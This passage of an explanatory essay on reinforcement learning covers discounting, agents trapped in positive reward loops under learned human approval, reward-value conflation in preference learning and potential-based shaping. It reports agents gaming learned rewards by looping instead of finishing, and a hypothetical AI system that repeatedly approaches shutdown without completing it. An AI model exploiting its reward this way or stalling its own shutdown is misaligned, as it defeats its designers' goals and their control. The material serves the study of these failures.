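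A step cost also works less well if the learning method tolerates small errors. Ho and colleagues' method assigns probabilities to different possible value functions. When rewards don't vary by chance, the exact version gives no significant probability to policies that might never reach the goal. To make the calculation practical, they had to relax the requirement that the values satisfy the equation exactly, and this version can give such policies substantial probability. In the corridor, for example, a false value for staying violates the equation by only the step cost of 0.01, so a method that accepts errors of that size may not reject it.

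If a task always ends, the designer can rely on its outcomes to correct the value estimates. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, learned without a discount and received a reward only for winning. Early games between two untrained copies often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, but they ended, and the estimates could be corrected against each result. After about 300,000 games, the first version played roughly as well as the best earlier backgammon programs. Undiscounted bootstrapping can work very well, but an agent that can avoid the end of its task doesn't get the same correction.

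Fixing the values in rewardless loops at 0, as Xuan and colleagues propose, requires the designer or the algorithm to identify which states form such loops, and that depends on the policy. Cell 4, for example, is a rewardless loop if the agent always stays there, so its value should be 0, but its value should be 1 if the agent moves right. If the value were permanently fixed at 0, the learned values would not guide the agent to the goal, so the algorithm would have to check for loops again whenever the policy changed.

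A time limit removes the loops if the agent's estimates depend on the time left. "Cell 4 with seven steps left" can lead to "cell 4 with six steps left" but never back, and every state with no time left has a value of 0. If the agent keeps only one estimate for cell 4, that estimate still depends on itself. Even when the estimates include the time left, staying has the same value as going to the goal until the last step, so the agent may put off reaching the goal until then.

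The designer could also end the run at random, with the same probability at every step. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is equivalent to discounting, with a discount factor of γ corresponding to a probability of 1 − γ that the task ends at each step. At a γ of 0.99, the agent values future rewards as if its run would last 100 steps on average.

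### The cost of discounting and its other use

Discounting can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent must choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 ten steps later. The designer, who wants the most reward, would choose the 2. At a γ of 0.9, the later reward is worth 0.70, so the agent takes the 1. At 0.95, it is worth 1.20, so the agent waits. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that neither the values nor the resulting behaviour need match the undiscounted objective.

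They nevertheless defend the practice. Researchers rarely set γ to 1, even when they judge an agent by its total undiscounted reward, and γ often stays below 1 when an algorithm learns it from data. A shorter-sighted policy can be much easier to learn. It may also lose little, because the agent chooses again at every step, looking ahead from its new position. This last argument is reasonable for tasks in which the agent can change course, but it doesn't help with an irreversible choice, such as taking the 1 and giving up the 2.

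There is also a statistical reason to discount. Many agents estimate from data where each action leads, then plan as if those estimates were exact. With little data, they can overfit, choosing a policy that exploits chance patterns. A lower γ makes distant, uncertain predictions count for less and leaves fewer policies that could be optimal. Statisticians call this kind of deliberate restriction regularisation. *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization* (2023), by Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, cites work by Jiang and colleagues, who found that planning with a γ below the task's true one often gives better policies, even when they are scored with the true γ. The benefit was greater with smaller data sets. A designer can therefore use one γ to define success and a lower one to plan.

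The same paper also identifies a weakness. Planning with a lower γ gives the same best policy as mixing every action's estimated results with a single shared distribution of next states. The planner acts as if the agent sometimes landed in a random state whatever it did. These random landings add the same amount to every action's value, so the mixing can change which action ranks highest only by weakening the influence of the real estimates.

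If the true γ is 0.99 and the planner uses 0.9, the shared distribution gets a weight of about 9%. This weight doesn't depend on how often the agent has tried an action, so the planner in effect adds one imaginary observation to the data for an action tried ten times and 100 to the data for an action tried a thousand times, although the second needs less correction. Rathnam and colleagues found that adding the same number of imaginary observations to every action worked better than a lower γ in their test environments, and they derived a formula that sets the amount separately for each action.

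An agent that has spent a long time in a circuit has probably observed a few actions thousands of times and the rest hardly at all. If its designer lowers γ to end the circuit sooner, a planner of this kind will discount its well-supported estimates by the same proportion as its guesses.

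## When predicted approval is paid out at every step

A false value in a loop fades when γ is below 1 because no reward arrives to support it. An agent that collects the learned signal as reward loses this protection. Suppose it can stay in some state and receive a predicted reward of p at every step. The Bellman equation for staying is then V = p + γV, and with γ below 1 its only solution is:

V = p / (1 − γ)

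More experience only brings the agent's estimate closer to this value, because that is the correct return under the reward it receives. Discounting lowers the loop's value, but never to zero.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone describe agents that get stuck this way when their reward is a prediction of human approval.

### How approval creates a loop

In Knox and Stone's experiments, a person watches an agent and teaches it with two keys, one for reward (+1) and one for punishment (−1). TAMER, a program from their earlier work, learns to predict how much reward the trainer will give for each action in each state. A standard TAMER agent takes the action with the highest prediction and ignores later rewards (γ = 0). They asked what happens when an agent instead treats the predictions as ordinary reward and adds them up over future steps.

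In the corridor, for example, a trainer might press the reward key whenever the agent moves right and do nothing when it moves left. An agent that paces between cells 3 and 4 moves right on every second step, so it earns an average of 0.5 per step. At a γ of 0.99, pacing has a discounted return of about 50, whereas moving from cell 4 to the goal earns 1 and ends the run. The agent goes to the goal only if γ is below about 0.62. Punishing moves to the left would cancel the gain from pacing, but only if the trainer did it consistently.

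Knox and Stone call a loop with a net gain a positive circuit. If γ is 1 and the task ends at the goal, no reward for reaching the goal can match such a circuit, because the circuit's total reward grows without limit. They add that a γ slightly below 1 may not help. In their example, a circuit that yields a reward of 0.5 per step at a γ of 0.99 is worth about 50. The 2012 paper's text gives this value, but its formula gives 100, an error that their later article corrects.

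Positive circuits are likely because people tend to reward more than they punish. Knox and Stone checked the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 on the video game Tetris and 19 on a driving task called mountain car. Forty-five gave more positive than negative reward overall, and one gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more reward than punishment.

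Designers of earlier systems had mostly avoided the problem, apparently without identifying it. They usually chose a γ between 0.7 and 0.9, lower than is normal for hand-coded rewards. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% of its full value.

### What happened as γ rose

In mountain car, a simulated car has to drive back and forth between two hills until it can reach the top of one. Knox and Stone trained new agents on fixed reward models that TAMER had learned from the 19 trainers, using 15 values of γ. Each agent had 4,000 runs of up to 400 steps, and they measured its performance over the last 500 runs.

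At a γ of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, in which the car failed to reach the top before time ran out. At 0.99, the same happened with 18 of them. Yet for every model, the agent collected more predicted reward per run at a γ of 1 than at 0. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models at a γ of 1, and each agent was repeating a circuit.

The agents with a γ of 1 performed well for a time, then quickly fell to the worst possible score. With further experience, they had learned that avoiding the goal yielded more reward.

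The results for intermediate values of γ are less certain, because a different learning algorithm might have found policies that earned more predicted reward. The training data also had a weakness, because the 19 trainers had taught agents with a γ of 0, which respond only to immediate approval. People probably adapt to the agent they are teaching, so they might have taught a far-sighted agent differently.

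Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which each trainer taught an agent that was already using the γ under test. They recruited trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and obtained usable data from 42 of them. The agent had to cross a grid of 30 cells, and the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. It recalculated its values about 40 times per step, so it almost always acted optimally for its current reward model. A failure would therefore point to the reward or the discount rather than to poor planning. Training stopped after the agent reached the goal five times or took 300 steps.

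Success again fell as γ rose. Agents with a γ of 0 reached the goal all five times significantly more often than agents with a γ of 0.9 (p = 0.03) or 1 (p = 0.0006). The difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant, but each group had only seven to ten trainers, too few to pinpoint the γ at which success starts to fall.

The trainers adapted, but not enough to remove the loops. When γ was 0, every trainer gave more reward than punishment, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave more punishment. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. After training, 35 of the 42 reward models still contained at least one positive circuit, including half of those from trainers who had mostly punished. Within each group, any agents that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than those that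 did.

### Why γ can also be too low

A γ of 0 worked well in the grid because trainers could reward individual moves, so the predicted immediate reward was enough to identify a good move. It fails if the moves toward the goal earn no reward until the last one. Knox and Stone don't calculate this case, but the failure follows from the definition of return.

Suppose a proxy pays p on every step that the agent stays with it. If the agent leaves, it gets nothing until the k-th step, when it receives a final reward of R and the run ends. Staying forever is worth p/(1 − γ), and leaving is worth γ^(k−1)R. The agent does better by leaving if:

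γ^(k−1)(1 − γ) > p/R

For example, if the proxy gives a reward of 1 per step and the goal gives 20 on the fifth step, then k is 5 and p/R is 0.05.

| γ | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | stay |
| 0.8 | 5 | 8.19 | leave |
| 0.9 | 10 | 13.12 | leave |
| 0.95 | 20 | 16.29 | stay |
| 0.99 | 100 | 19.21 | stay |

The agent leaves only if γ is between about 0.6 and 0.93. Above that range, the small proxy rewards add up to more than the goal is worth. Below it, the agent discounts the goal so heavily that a few immediate rewards outweigh it. If the agent stays at the proxy with γ at 0.99, a designer could get it to leave by lowering γ to 0.9, but lowering γ further to 0.5 would make it stay again.

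The range of γ that works narrows as the goal gets further away. With the same rewards, it is about 0.26 to 0.94 when the goal is three steps away and 0.78 to 0.91 when it is seven steps away. At eight steps or more, no value of γ works. The most favourable γ for a goal k steps away is (k − 1)/k, which is 0.8 for five steps. For a route of 19 steps, like the one in Knox and Stone's grid, the final reward would have to be about 50 times the proxy reward per step for even the best γ to stop the agent fixating on the proxy.

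No discount can help if the proxy gives as much reward per step as the goal gives once. This was the case in the corridor when the agent collected cell 4's value of 1 as a reward.

Rewarding the steps along the route removes the lower limit on γ. If each step gives slightly more reward than the proxy, the agent will leave the proxy even with a γ of 0, which explains why complete discounting could work for trainers who rewarded good moves. The upper limit remains because the agent still gives up all future reward when it reaches the goal.

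### Letting the task continue past the goal

Knox and Stone's later work dealt with the upper limit by changing what happens at the goal. Their 2012 experiments used an episodic task, in which reaching the goal ended the run and stopped the approval. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) compared this with a continuing version, in which the agent moves from the goal straight back to the start and counts the reward it earns there as a result of having reached the goal.

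In the example from the table, if the agent returns to the proxy each time it reaches the goal, it earns 20 every five steps, an average of 4 per step, whereas staying earns 1. When γ is close to 1, the choice depends on these averages, and the agent leaves at any γ from about 0.58 up to, but not including, 1. A trainer's overall generosity also stops affecting the choice of an agent that plans well, because adding the same amount to every reward raises both averages equally.

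The experiment, which used 107 trainers and the same grid, supported this reasoning. Agents succeeded at similar rates for every γ below 1, and the group with γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. Success rates fell at γ = 1, as Knox and Stone had expected, because total reward in an endless task is infinite without discounting.

The continuing version also revealed a drawback of heavy discounting. Knox and Stone tested the agents that had learned the route from ten cells off it. Of the 19 agents with a γ of 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten cells. They then blocked the usual route. Nine of the 19 agents found another way to the goal, compared with one of 14 at a γ of 0.9 and none at lower values. An agent with a low γ learns which moves its trainer likes but little about where they lead, so it does badly when those moves stop working. The comparison isn't perfect, because agents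 with different discounts may have visited different cells during training.

This success depended on updating the value of every cell many times per step, which is practical with 30 cells but not in a large task. Knox and Stone therefore tried an algorithm that plans by simulating routes from the agent's current position, so nearby cells receive most of the updates. With the continuing task and a γ of 0.99, agents using this method first reached the goal after an average of 272 steps, compared with 93 for agents that updated every cell, and were much less likely to reach it ten times before training ended.

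Knox and Stone's explanation again involves the trainers' generosity. All value estimates start at 0 and most rewards are positive, so the cells that the algorithm updates most often soon look better than those it has barely considered. The agent stays near these cells, so they are updated even more. It rarely gets close to the goal, so the trainer has no opportunity to reward the moves that lead there. The cause differs from that of a positive circuit in an episodic task, where avoiding the goal does earn more predicted reward. Here reaching the goal would earn more, but the agent hasn't done the calculations that would show this.

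One possible remedy is to start the estimates at the average reward instead of 0, though Knox and Stone didn't test this. Starting them much higher would make the agent explore so widely that it would seem to ignore its trainer for a long time.

They also repeated the mountain-car experiment as a continuing task, using the old reward models and a learning algorithm that favours recently visited states. Performance was better than in the episodic version at every γ from 0.3 upwards, but it still fell steadily as γ rose above 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9.

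Another experiment added a pit closer to the start than the goal was. In an episodic task with only a goal, a trainer can succeed by punishing everything, because the agent then hurries to end the run. With a pit, the same strategy sends the agent into the pit. The continuing version with full updates again worked best. But in the episodic version, agents that mainly updated nearby cells succeeded more often than agents that updated every cell. Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planners were less likely to find the positive circuits. If they are right, improving an agent's planning before correcting its reward can make its behaviour worse.

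Knox and Stone advised using a low γ or presenting the task as continuing, and preferring a low γ in practical applications until someone solved the problem with local updates. These are early results from two small tasks, and Knox and Stone warn that different keys, instructions or algorithms could change them.

### How later methods handle the problem

Some later methods avoid adding up approval. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) introduces COACH, an algorithm that treats feedback as a judgement of whether an action was better or worse than the agent's current behaviour. COACH uses that judgement to adjust the policy directly, so the agent has no approval to add up over time.

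In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people watch two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and choose the better one instead of pressing a reward key. A neural network learns to assign a reward to each step so that the clips people chose tend to have higher totals. The agent still tries to maximise the sum of the predicted rewards.

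Comparing equally long clips removes the bias towards praise, because adding the same amount to every step raises both totals equally. For the same reason, the comparisons can't determine whether a typical step should have a positive or a negative reward. Christiano and colleagues set the average reward to zero. The choice matters in a task that can end early, because adding a small constant to every step can give a harmless loop a positive total reward.

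Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, tested the effect in 90 small grid worlds with simulated preferences. They learned a score for each action and compared two agents. One always took the action with the highest score, while the other treated the scores as rewards and maximized their undiscounted total. They predicted that the second agent would never end a run if some loop had a positive total, and would always end it if every loop had a negative total. The two agents performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs, but the prediction was correct in 73 of those. Using learned scores as rewards therefore doesn't always cause this problem, but when it does, the loop totals largely determine whether the agent keeps going or ends the run.

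One remedy is to treat a finished run as continuing forever with a reward of 0, and to include some of these empty steps in the clips that people compare. The comparisons then show how good a normal step is relative to having finished. In the grid worlds, this moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. Designers can also give every run the same length, so the agent gains nothing by delaying the end.

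The same fault occurs in adversarial imitation learning, which rewards an agent for behavior that a second network can't distinguish from an expert's. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that always-positive rewards encourage the agent to prolong a run, while always-negative ones encourage it to end the run early. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) proposes learning a reward for the state after the run ends, so that finishing has a value of its own.

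None of these remedies relies on a particular γ, and research on learning from preferences offers little guidance on choosing one. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) suggests using the same discount that people apply when they judge clips, but calls this advice speculative and notes that researchers have not settled how people discount. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) uses a γ of 0.999 because an agent with a poorly learned reward may avoid the end of its task forever, which would give an infinitely negative return. This keeps the return finite but does little to discourage the behaviour, since the return from an endless loop is still 1,000 times its reward per step.

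Language models are a different case because they write an answer in tokens (words or parts of words) but usually receive their reward only once, as a score for the complete answer. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1. With a single reward at the end, a longer answer doesn't collect more reward simply by continuing, so the usual positive circuit can't form.

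A lower γ would mainly favour short answers. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens would receive about 0.37 of the full reward, and one of 2,000 tokens about 0.14. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this effect deliberately. It discounts the reward for a correct result according to the number of reasoning tokens, but does not discount the reward for correct formatting.

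Across a whole conversation, by contrast, many methods treat each prompt as a separate problem, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. Knox and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to setting γ to 0 between answers, and that developers of chat models had not justified the choice. It stops a model from prolonging a conversation to collect more predicted approval, but also from learning that a less pleasing answer now may lead to a better result later. A designer who raised γ between answers, or gave a score for every step within one, would have to deal with positive circuits again.

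## When a learned reward treats means as ends

Suppose a person watches two short clips of the agent in the corridor. In one, it moves from cell 3 to cell 4, and in the other, it moves back to cell 2. Neither clip includes any reward, but most people would choose the first because it takes the agent closer to the goal. If the reward is learned on the assumption that people judge only what happens within a clip, the only way to fit this choice is to give cell 4 a higher reward than cell 2. An agent trained on that reward may stop in cell 4 and never reach the goal.

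Cell 4 is a means to the goal, but the learned reward treats it as an end. Marklund and colleagues call this conflation and show that even a little can lead to the worst possible behaviour. The agent ends up in a positive circuit, as in Knox and Stone's experiments. Their circuits arose because people gave reward generously, whereas this one arises because people look ahead to the goal when they judge cell 4.

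### Measuring conflation

The definition uses the true reward r, the learned proxy r̂ and V∗, the value of each state when the agent follows the best policy. A proxy conflates reward and value if, apart from rescaling:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV∗

The degree of conflation, β (beta), is greater than 0 and at most 1. With β at 0.05, the proxy is 95% reward and 5% value, and with β at 1 it is value alone. Rescaling means multiplying the proxy by a positive number or adding the same constant in every state. Neither changes which policy is best in the endless tasks that Marklund and colleagues study.

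They judge a policy by its average reward per step, without discounting. Because an undiscounted sum over an endless task can be infinite, V∗ adds up how far each future reward is above or below the best policy's average. A state has a high V∗ if an agent that starts there will soon collect much more than the average.

### The three-state example

The example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, an instrumental goal with a reward of −1 and a terminal goal with a large reward, M. The agent has two actions, "move" and "stay". In the common state, "move" takes it to the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is. At the instrumental goal, "move" always takes it to the terminal goal. The agent can stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal, but from the terminal goal it always returns to the common state.

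Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step at each goal. It earns 99 in a cycle of 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal a reward of M/20, which is 5. Staying there brings 5 per step. Moving on brings 100 on the next step, but then the agent has to wait in the common state again. Over the full cycle, it collects 105 in 102 steps, an average of only 1.03 per step. An agent that maximises its average proxy reward therefore stays at the instrumental goal forever, even though the proxy gives the terminal goal 20 times as much reward.

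This comparison depends on the length of the wait. The size of M doesn't affect it, because the values of both options scale with M. A proxy reward of M/20 traps the agent only if ε is below 1/19, which means that leaving the common state takes more than 19 steps on average.

This proxy has a β of about 0.06. Even this small share of value does a lot of damage because the instrumental goal is only one step from the terminal goal and almost as valuable. If we set V∗ to 0 in the common state, it is about 97 at the instrumental goal and 99 at the terminal goal. The table shows how the agent's choice changes with β.

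| β | Proxy reward per step for staying | Average proxy reward for moving on | Better choice under the proxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 | 0.97 | move on |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.99 | move on |
| 0.05 | 3.90 | 1.02 | stay |
| 0.1 | 8.81 | 1.07 | stay |
| 0.5 | 48.03 | 1.45 | stay |
| 1 | 97.06 | 1.92 | stay |

The switch happens when β is just above 0.02. When ε is small and M is large, the critical β is roughly ε + 1/M, so less conflation is needed to cause the switch when the goal is rarer and more valuable.

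Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 1 states this as a general result for the example. For any minimum degree of conflation β, however small, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has an average true reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. In the proof, it is enough for ε to be below β/3 and M to be above 9/β². For a β of 0.05, that means an M above 3,600, although the table shows that an M of 100 can be enough.

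Conflation rewards the steps that a person would take towards the goal, which can be useful. Christiano and colleagues found that on some tasks, agents learned better from human choices than from the true reward, and they suggested that the choices gave more guidance along the way. But in the three-state example, the same kind of guidance keeps the agent from finishing.

Marklund and colleagues trace the failure to two properties of the task. Some states have high reward, but the agent can't visit them often. Other states have high value but well below average reward, and the agent can visit them often. The corridor has both properties, since reaching the goal ends the run and the agent can stay in cell 4 indefinitely.

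### How people's choices hide the difference

If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and want to be healthy. An assistant can't tell which from the choice alone. If it wrongly assumes she likes the taste, it will keep cooking vegetables when it could look for a healthier ice cream.

Christiano and colleagues' method, now the standard one, assumes that people compare clips only by the total reward within each. Under this assumption, the clip with the higher total has a 73% chance of being preferred if the totals differ by 1, and an 88% chance if they differ by 2.

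Marklund and colleagues assume instead that people add up the rewards before the clip's last state, plus the value of that state. This total, called the bootstrapped return, includes what people expect to happen after the clip ends.

Several studies support the idea that people look ahead when they judge behaviour. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* compares two clips of a car. One ends with the car speeding towards a brick wall, and the other ends after the car has escaped with a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so the standard model, which uses total reward, favours the first, although most people would probably choose the second. The paper's model instead scores a clip by its regret, which is how far the actions fall short of the best ones. This score takes account of the values of the first and last states. In a grid-world task, regret predicted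 people's choices better than total reward did, and the rewards learned with it led to better policies. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that people judge unfinished behaviour by imagining how it will continue.

Theorem 2 describes what the standard method learns if people choose by bootstrapped return. It assumes unlimited data and one-move clips, with both clips in each pair starting from the same state. The starting state's reward is then the same in both clips, so the person's choice depends only on the values of the two states the agent reaches. The standard method models this choice using the rewards of those two states, and it can fit the choices perfectly by making the difference in reward equal to the difference in value. If the comparisons link all the states, directly or through a chain, the learned reward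 equals value plus a constant, and β is 1.

Two kinds of comparison are enough in the three-state example. The person compares staying in the common state with reaching the instrumental goal, and staying at the instrumental goal with moving on to the terminal goal. In the second comparison, the person chooses to move on about 88% of the time. The learned reward is 97 higher at the instrumental goal than in the common state, but only 2 higher at the terminal goal than at the instrumental goal.

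Theorem 3 follows from this. If people judge states by V∗ and the data meet the same conditions, the agent gets the worst possible average whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). Under full conflation, then, the terminal goal doesn't need to be especially rare or valuable. With ε at 0.01, an M of 1.02 is enough. With ε at 0.5, so that the agent leaves the common state after two steps on average, M has to be only about 2.3.

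Real data rarely look like this. Christiano and colleagues' clips include many moves and generally start from different states. Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the standard method would learn a mixture of reward and value, in proportions that depend on the clips. Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment in that case too, but Theorem 3 doesn't cover it.

### Possible cases outside the example

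*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) provides the best real example. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. One agent trained for the paper climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues point to a video of this agent in which the learned reward is high as it moves up the ladder. They also note that the agent can return to the top rung any number of times, whereas completing the level ends the game. These observations fit their explanation, but they didn't estimate β for the learned reward or test whether removing the conflation would stop the agent from getting stuck.

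In another game, Private Eye, an agent paced back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped towards the suspect and missed. Marklund and colleagues think the learned reward had come to favour almost catching the suspect. They treat this as a separate problem from conflation.

In the Atari study, agents persistently exploited the learned reward only when the researchers had stopped collecting new choices. One possible reason is that a person who has seen the agent stop at the top of the ladder several times may no longer expect it to fetch the key, and so may stop preferring clips that end there. *A Regret Minimization Framework* notes that a preference can reverse when people expect a bad continuation, but Theorem 3 assumes that people always imagine the best one. If they did, the top rung would keep its high value however long the agent stayed there, and new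 choices of the same kind wouldn't correct the reward. The Atari result therefore suggests that people's judgements depend partly on what the agent actually does, though the study didn't test this explanation.

Marklund and colleagues add two hypothetical cases. In the first, a developer trains an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder on choices between transcripts of real therapy. Therapists often begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then gradually increase the time. If the learned reward assigns value to these early exercises for their own sake, the system may keep repeating them, because a cured patient leaves and brings no more reward. This can happen only if the system plans across sessions.

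The second case concerns an AI system whose user wants it to shut down. The steps towards shutdown are valuable to the user, so a conflated reward function would reward the system for taking them. The system could then get more reward by repeating such steps and never finishing. Its reason to stay on would be the reward for approaching shutdown, whereas the usual argument is that an AI system may resist shutdown because it needs to keep running to achieve some other goal.

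Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 applies only to their three-state example. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real tasks, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They leave a more general theorem to future work.

### Whether discounting would help

Marklund and colleagues compare long-run averages, so their theorems don't cover an agent that discounts. The following calculation uses the transitions in their example, but it is not theirs.

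Let the common state's proxy reward be 0, and let ρ (rho) be the instrumental goal's proxy reward divided by the terminal goal's. If the common state is slow enough, an agent at the instrumental goal discounts everything after the wait to almost nothing. By the previous section's inequality, with the goal one move away, moving on is then better if:

γ < 1 − ρ

For the M/20 proxy, ρ is 0.05, so the agent moves on if γ is below 0.95.

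The example's transitions allow an exact check. The agent reaches the terminal goal in one certain step, returns to the common state on the next and then leaves it with probability ε per step. Including all later cycles changes the condition to:

γ < (1 − ρ) / (1 − ε(1 − ρ))

With ε at 0.01, the limit for the M/20 proxy rises from 0.95 to 0.96. As γ approaches 1, the formula gives the same condition for getting stuck as Marklund and colleagues' proof. The next table applies the formula to the earlier degrees of conflation, again with M at 100 and ε at 0.01.

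| β | ρ | The agent moves on if γ is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

An ordinary discount can therefore keep the agent from getting stuck if conflation is mild. Under full conflation, γ would have to be so low that the agent ignored almost everything beyond its next step. The designer also has to choose γ without knowing β or ρ. The signal from Ward's reward-predicting node fades while the agent stays, but a finished reward function doesn't, so a γ that is slightly too high leaves the agent stuck permanently.

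### Learning what people expect

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose changing the model of human choice. They assume that people choose according to bootstrapped return, and use this assumption to learn a reward function and a value function together. The value function accounts for what people expect to happen after a clip. The agent then trains on the reward function alone.

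Clips that end in the same state help to separate immediate reward from expected future reward. In the three-state example, one clip might show the agent moving from the common state to the instrumental goal, and another might show it staying at the instrumental goal. The person expects the same future after each, so the clips differ only in their immediate rewards, which are 0 for the first and −1 for the second. The person chooses the first clip about 73% of the time. From such choices, the method can learn that the instrumental goal itself has a negative reward.

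People's expectations can be wrong. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid and wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings it back on the right. The person will prefer clips in which the robot moves left. A regret-based method that assumes the person knows how the grid works would infer that something on the left is rewarding. Marklund and Van Roy's method can instead infer that the person assigns a high value to the left edge, and still learn that only the treasure is rewarding.

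They prove that if a reward function and a value function together fit all of a person's preferences between clips, the reward function correctly ranks endless futures. The proof assumes that some reward function represents the person's preferences between those futures. It also assumes that the person compares clips by imagining how each would continue, always using the same picture of the agent's behaviour and of how the world works. In that picture, what happens in a clip must not affect how often the agent visits each state in the long run. A person who thinks a clip shows an irreversible mistake may violate this last condition.

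Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a grid of 25 cells with two simulated people. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner, but one believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The method recovered the same reward function from both sets of choices. When the two clips in each pair ended in different cells, it needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per choice, so one person working at that speed would need 12 to 21 hours. The method learned a separate number for each cell in this test, so a neural network might need fewer choices.

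Learning slowed considerably when Marklund and Van Roy multiplied one simulated person's value function by 2, 4 or 8. When expected future reward is large, it determines almost every choice, so little can be learned from those choices about the rewards within the clips. This is a serious drawback because conflation does the most harm when a state has high value and little reward. Using only clips that end in the same state sped up learning, especially when the values were large. Such clips are easy to get in a small grid but much harder to get in a video game or a conversation, where the same state may never occur twice.

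The method also has to be very accurate. In the three-state example with M at 100 and ε at 0.01, overestimating the instrumental goal's reward by 2% of M is enough to trap an agent that doesn't discount. An error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 is about five times as large. A lower γ would make the agent less sensitive to such errors, so a designer might need both a better model of choice and a discount.

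Both simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes, so the test can't show how well the method works with real people. Van Roy (2025) also points out in *Reward Learning* that people may judge the agent's situation by features that the agent's own summary of it leaves out. A learning method would then have to discover which features people pay attention to as well as how much they value them.

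## Rewarding progress instead of the current state

The agents in the last two sections receive reward for being in a high-scoring state, so they can collect it again by staying there or returning. A designer can instead reward the agent for the change in its score. The agent then gains reward when it moves to a better state and loses at least as much when it moves back.

### The circling bicycle

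Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

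*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced several well-known failures of added rewards to rewards that do not cancel out when the agent goes back. Klassen's lecture slides on the paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the problem with a short row of states. Each ordinary move has a reward of −1, and the move into the goal has a reward of 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1. Each circuit back and forth then gives a total reward of 1, like the positive circuits that trapped Knox and Stone's agents. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move away from the goal, the circuit totals −2, as it did without the bonus.

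Ng and colleagues' formula applies such penalties automatically. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential (Φ is the Greek letter phi), and adds this amount to the reward for each move from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the agent's own discount factor. Researchers call any added reward of this kind shaping, and this version potential-based shaping.

An agent that loops between two states with scores of 0.2 and 0.8 earns 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 per circuit if its reward is the score of each state it enters. If its reward is the undiscounted change in score, it gains 0.6 on the way up and loses 0.6 on the way down, so the total is 0. Under the full formula with γ = 0.9, it receives 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.52 on the way up and 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.62 on the way down, a total of −0.10 per circuit.

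The same cancellation happens on any path. When the agent adds up the discounted payments along the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except at the two ends:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

On an endless path with γ below 1, the first term on the right shrinks to 0. On a path that ends, the term is 0 if the designer gives the final state a score of 0. In both cases, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. In the two-state loop, an agent that starts in the lower state has a shaped return of −0.2 whether it circles forever or never leaves that state.

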